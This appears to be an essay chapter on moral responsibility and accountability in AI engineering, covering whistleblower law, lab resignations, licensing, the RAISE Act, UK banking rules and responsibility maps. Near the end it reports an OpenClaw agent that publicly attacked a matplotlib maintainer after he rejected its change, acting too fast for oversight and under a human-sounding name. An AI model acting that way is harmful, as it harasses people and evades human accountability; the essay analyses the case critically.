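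Noticing problems may not be the main difficulty for engineers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project they worked on at their current company. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes should help engineers build power, including collective power, as well as identify issues.

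Collective refusal also weakens the excuse that someone else will do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, though the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

A lack of power excuses an engineer only from what she could not do. A tester, for example, may be unable to stop a release, but she can usually still write a short email asking who is missing from the data.

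### What whistleblower law protects

Reporting is less risky if the law stops the employer from retaliating. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of frontier AI developers pointed out that many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

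California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

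The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who report to their employer or the authorities and, in limited cases such as imminent danger to the public, people who go to the press.

The loan team's tester would have little protection in California. Her employer is not a frontier developer, a loan model is not a catastrophic risk, and lending law does not prohibit discrimination against the self-employed. If she told a newspaper about the model and the company fired her, she might well have no claim. Her moral reasons for speaking up would be just as strong, but we could not fairly blame her much for staying silent.

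### The resignations of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who clearly see the dangers keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

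Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Engineers at Anthropic may think his estimate is far too high, but none of them can now claim they weren't warned.

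David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public on October 3, had written some of the company's responsible-AI practices. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). He nevertheless told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

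Robinson blamed the rush from one launch to the next rather than careless colleagues. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote in The Atlantic, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted developers to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, according to *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

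On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that for years he told himself the risks were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved. He says he is not judging those who stay, but asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of such a dangerous effort. Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer, and invites those who leave to join efforts like it.

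### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, had already made a fuller case for working there. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and says that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this. He went anyway, for several reasons:

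- AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and showing how to test for it.
- Even if governments slow AI down, someone has to use the extra time to work out how to make it safe.
- One person's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall. Carlsmith doubts that Anthropic does, but is less sure than he would like to be.

Carlsmith writes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway. Like George's, his argument is a justification, so it depends on how people behave after they take the job. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting, argues that people who believe the company is better for the world than its rivals have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which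 makes it easier for them to justify compromising on safety to do so. An employee could make a series of these compromises while sincerely believing that each was for the sake of safety.

Carlsmith acknowledges several of these pressures. Working among like-minded colleagues might change his views, and because he has decided for now to accept shares in Anthropic, he could lose money if the company put safety ahead of profit. Before joining, he secured the freedom to publish his opinions about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. If he finds he can't write what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

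The case for staying is much stronger for some jobs than for others. The public learned about risks from Robinson's reports, and a less careful successor might disclose less. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, so someone who stays in a job like his for the sake of safety has to explain how the work reduces risk. Bengio's call is aimed at safety-minded staff, whose departure may be the greatest loss. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers would object to a reckless release. If 200 of them leave, only 100 of the remaining 800 researchers would object. How serious that loss is depends on whether executives listen to objections, and outsiders have little evidence about whether they do.

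Staff who leave can still try to influence the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they could take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. There he can criticise a release without his employer losing money, but he can see only what the companies agree to show him or the law requires them to disclose.

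## Proposals to attach duties to named people

Engineers decide for themselves whether to object, stay or resign, and outsiders can rarely hold them to their decisions. Several proposals would give named people duties that outsiders can check, while keeping the reviews and tests that may prevent harm.

| Design | People it names | Their power | Their penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Engineers who build commercial AI | To refuse unsafe work | Loss of their licence |
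| New York's original RAISE Act | Senior staff at large frontier developers | Up to the company | None specified |
| UK banking rules | Senior managers of financial firms | To run their part of the firm | Fines, bans and, in extreme cases, prison |
| Responsibility maps | Everyone with a safety task | Up to the employer | None |

### Licensing AI engineers

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed in 2025 making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need standard training, proof of competence and a licence. The profession would write binding technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could accuse an engineer of malpractice before a tribunal of her peers, and she could lose her livelihood.

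Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in the first months of COVID-19, some of them built, tested and put to use within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients. Under Sharma's proposal, making such errors in a medical tool would be malpractice.

Structural engineers can lose their licences over designs they approve. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change that doubled the load on one connection, and the engineers had approved the drawings without checking the connection. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. They argued that fabricators usually designed such connections, but a state court ruled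 that engineers could not pass on the responsibility that came with the seal. If the loan model had needed a seal, whoever signed for it would have had a strong reason to find out which records were missing.

A tribunal could also hear complaints that a court would reject. The 600 self-employed applicants may have no legal claim for their financial losses, but they could ask a tribunal to examine the data engineer's conduct. However, taking away his licence would not compensate them.

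One objection is that AI engineering has no settled standards to enforce. Choi raises the same objection to malpractice standards. Sharma replies that the field should professionalise precisely because it is immature, since forming a profession would force engineers to agree on standards.

Earlier attempts to license software engineers are not encouraging. ACM opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought the idea premature. The body that sets American engineering exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few programmers needed the licence, though, so the low turnout is weak evidence about a compulsory licence. Some standards also seem clear enough to enforce already, judging by the COVID-19 tools. A tribunal could fairly punish an engineer for a basic testing error, but it would have more trouble judging how much accuracy a modeller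 should give up for fairness.

Licences also keep people out of an occupation. A 2015 White House report concluded that most research had not found that licensing improved quality or safety, although quality is hard to measure. Self-taught programmers and small firms would probably find the training hardest to afford. Sharma recognises that a profession might use its rules to limit competition, and recommends ways to prevent this.

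The most serious objection is that a licensed engineer can still have no say over a release. Sharma expects licensed engineers to refuse orders to build faster if obeying would risk malpractice. This would be more effective than one engineer's refusal today, because the company could legally replace a licensed engineer only with another, who would face the same risk. The excuse that someone else would have built it would become weaker. But the company might move the work abroad, or find one compliant engineer to sign for systems she had barely examined, who would then resemble a moral crumple zone.

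A person would still have to sign for code written by an AI system because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, the system cannot lose a professional licence.

### The senior officer New York removed

Unlike most engineers, executives have power over releases, so some laws assign duties to them instead. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025. A State Senate version of the bill would have required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An independent auditor would have assessed each year whether the company had given these people enough power.

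That version had no specific penalty for the people named. The state could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the duties belonged to the developer. Companies could also redact the published protocol to protect employees' privacy, so the public might never have learned the names.

In March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the whole text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require developers to name a senior officer responsible for compliance. They must describe their "internal governance practices" and give the state three contacts to receive inquiries. The maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million. A developer accused of causing harm may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

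According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment also removed the annual audit, the ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the section protecting employees who report dangers. For an ordinary engineer, the loss of that protection probably matters most. With a named officer, she would have known whom to warn, and the protection would have made it safer to do so.

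### Senior managers at British banks

Britain began assigning duties to named people in banking in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to hold executives to account. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the system. They must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in her area, they can fine or ban her, but only if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

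The system also covers some technical staff. Each year, firms must certify that employees in certain risky jobs, such as approving trading algorithms for use, are fit to do them. Most other bank staff must follow basic rules, such as acting with due skill and care. Those rules would apply to an engineer who built the loan model inside a British bank, but not to the five engineers at an outside software company.

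In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform. TSB had already agreed to pay £48.65 million. Abarca's position was much like that of a tester who accepts a reviewer's "looks fine", but his written responsibilities and the regulator's powers made it possible to penalise him personally.

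Evidence on whether the system improves conduct is mostly opinion. In the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, notes that the survey covered only 120 firms, less than 10% of the total. The firms were also answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to answer favourably. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* notes that the evaluation also found an unintended lack of diversity in recruitment.

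Firms reported few conduct breaches. In about four and a half years, they notified the PRA of 16 by senior managers, across roughly 7,850 approved posts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. They also reported 104 by certified staff. The regulator called the total "modest". Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to report them. The PRA had not formally rejected any applicant, but firms can withdraw an application before the decision, so its checks may still have had an effect.

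The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) credits the regime with raising standards but acknowledges its administrative costs. The government and regulators now aim to halve the burden without weakening individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*.

If AI developers had such a system, an ordinary engineer would probably notice it through her manager. An executive who might have to prove that she took reasonable steps has a reason to ask for test results and read them. She also has a reason to collect signatures from her staff, which could shift the blame back to people with less power.

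### Maps of who does what

A responsibility map shows how the jobs of many people fit together, whereas a manager's statement covers one job. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, explain how to draw such a map for AI systems that could injure people. Specialists in safety, law, software and the system's field of use list the people, organisations and AI systems involved. They add each one's tasks and what it passes to the others, such as data or a warning, and draw arrows to show who depends on whom. They then consider how each task could fail, using prompts such as "missing", "misassigned", "overloaded" and "late".

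A map of the loan model might reveal these problems:

| Task | Person with the task | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell later users about deleted records | Nobody | Missing | Give it to the data engineer |
| Test groups that the data leaves out | Tester, who has no list of deletions | Insufficient | Send her the list |
| Overrule doubtful scores | Loan officers, with under a minute each | Overloaded | Allow more time |

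People could have found the first problem without thinking of the self-employed, because the map would have shown one person deleting data, another reusing it, and no arrow connecting them.

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on Uber's crash in Tempe. Their map shows how poor risk assessment contributed to a late warning from the car, which left Rafaela Vasquez less time to act. But Uber's engineers remain anonymous, so the map represents its self-driving unit as a single institution. Outsiders who draw a map after an accident may therefore be unable to solve the problem of many hands, whereas a company that draws its own map beforehand can name the people involved.

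They also mapped a tool they are developing to help doctors predict complications of type 2 diabetes. The prompts showed that nobody was responsible for checking the quality of the software used to build the tool. Many of the proposed safeguards against wrong predictions fell to the doctor, who would have to interpret the tool's explanations, talk to the patient and rely on her own expertise. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the tool might increase the doctor's burden of risk. The duties on a complete map can therefore still be divided unfairly, but the map lets people see this before anyone is hurt.

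A map gives an ordinary engineer a definite task in place of a vague expectation. If she does the task and keeps a record, the map can help protect her from unfair blame, but she can't excuse skipping it by saying she thought it was someone else's job. The map itself imposes no penalty, and *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that engineering duties of this kind support accountability without determining legal liability.

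*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a grid that outsiders can use to decide whom to question. The grid has groups of people along one side and stages of development along the other. Each cell records how much responsibility a group had at that stage, and interviewers ask more questions where responsibility is greatest.

Maps also go out of date. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose owner replaces its model or raises its speed limit. Either change can undermine the original case for the robot's safety. At the power plant, a map drawn when the detector only triggered alarms would have been wrong once the technician connected it to the gate. Evidence that maps prevent accidents is also missing. Ryan and colleagues have validated theirs mainly through review by experts and peers.

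### A culture in which staff can respond

Maps and licences depend on people acting on their duties once they know them. In 2020 and 2021, researchers interviewed 63 employees of one large multinational technology company about AI ethics, including who is responsible for AI. Some thought everyone shared the responsibility, others named the engineers, the product owner or the chief executive, and several did not know. Some systems no longer had an owner because the people who built them had left.

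One employee complained that ethics frameworks let people tick a box and consider themselves free of responsibility. This supports the critics of responsible-AI practices, but it is one person's impression of colleagues. Others doubted that an ethics committee would know enough about the systems it oversaw.

The researchers, who draw on feminist theory, want companies to make it safe for staff to admit harm and put it right, rather than find a culprit for each failure. They also want companies to value maintaining old systems as highly as creating new ones, and to give engineers time to think about the people their systems affect. At the loan company, somebody would have had paid time to look after the old dataset and find out who was still using it.

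This proposal names no one and sets no penalty, so it depends on the employer's goodwill. The researchers acknowledge that the profit motive may keep it from working, and that the extra work may fall on junior or disadvantaged staff. They also found most of their interviewees through other interviewees, which may have overrepresented people already interested in ethics.

Their proposal is more compatible with naming people than it first appears. A system without an owner needs a named person to look after it, and a company with a just culture can give someone that job without committing to punish them for every failure.

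### When nobody can answer

All these designs need an organisation that can assign duties and people who can carry them out. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements have nobody who could be accountable, however hard everyone tries. An accountable person must be able to answer for her conduct, and an institution must give her that role. Expertise alone does not make someone a company director, for example, because the position exists only under an institution's rules. If no suitable person holds such a role, better documents won't help until the arrangement changes.

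Nguyen and colleagues turned this argument into a test of 20 questions, drawing on 15 publications and their 27 interviews. Each question checks for one condition that undermines accountability. They tried the test on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him, too quickly for any human supervisor to have intervened. The agent had accounts under a human-sounding name, and OpenClaw's default template for agents included the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took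 the agent's side.

The test found 17 of the 20 conditions:

| Subject | What the questions ask | Conditions found |
|---|---|---|
| People and organisations | Does a particular person answer for harm? Is it clear which organisation does? Does this hold when agents or models form chains? Do powerful companies follow the same rules? | 4 of 4 |
| Punishment | Is the AI a legal person? Is it like a natural person? Has anyone examined the assumption that it cannot be punished? | 3 of 3 |
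| Rules | Is the law clear? Do the people building or running the system engage with standards? | 2 of 2 |
| Causes | Can anyone explain an output? Can anyone trace harm to its source? | 2 of 2 |
| Moral capacity | Can the AI understand or learn from consequences? | 1 of 1 |
| Time | Can human oversight keep up? Will it last as the system changes? | 2 of 2 |
| Shifting blame | Do responsible people keep their responsibility? Can they intervene? Do people think independently of the AI? Can they tell it from a human? | 3 of 4 |
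| Excuses | Do people avoid claiming that the system is too complex to govern? | 0 of 1 |
| Profit | Does accountability survive commercial pressure? | 0 of 1 |

This result does not mean that OpenClaw is 85% unaccountable, because the questions are unweighted and some concern the software itself rather than the people around it. The loan model would also fail at least three of them, since it is neither a legal nor a natural person and can't learn from punishment, yet the team lead, the software company and the bank could all answer for what it did.

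The evidence is also thin. Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources about one system, which they chose partly because it was unusually autonomous. They acknowledge that this choice may explain some of the 17 conditions, and that the other three may exist but not appear in their sources. They suggest trying the test on more strictly governed systems, such as credit scoring.

Even in the OpenClaw case, somebody set the agent running and could be held accountable, although that person went unidentified for a week. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, but a licence, like a contract, does not normally bind third parties. In California, AB 316 would also stop the operator from arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

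Of the 20 conditions, Nguyen and colleagues treat only those that come from the AI's own incapacity as permanent. For these, they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting where people may use the system. A company can fix some of the other conditions by assigning duties clearly, and governments could fix others by changing the law or companies' incentives.

Their argument is still a serious challenge to the designs above, none of which fits OpenClaw well. Sharma's licences are for commercial products, but OpenClaw is a free project with hundreds of contributors. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Britain's banking rules apply to financial firms. Contributors could draw up a responsibility map, but no designated owner could make the others follow it, and no one could switch off every copy.

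Naming the operator would be more useful than naming a contributor who once fixed a small bug and has no control over what strangers do with the software. A website could require every account an agent uses to list a human operator, and could suspend accounts that do not. Operators could still lie, but someone in Shambaugh's position would more often have a person to contact on the first day.
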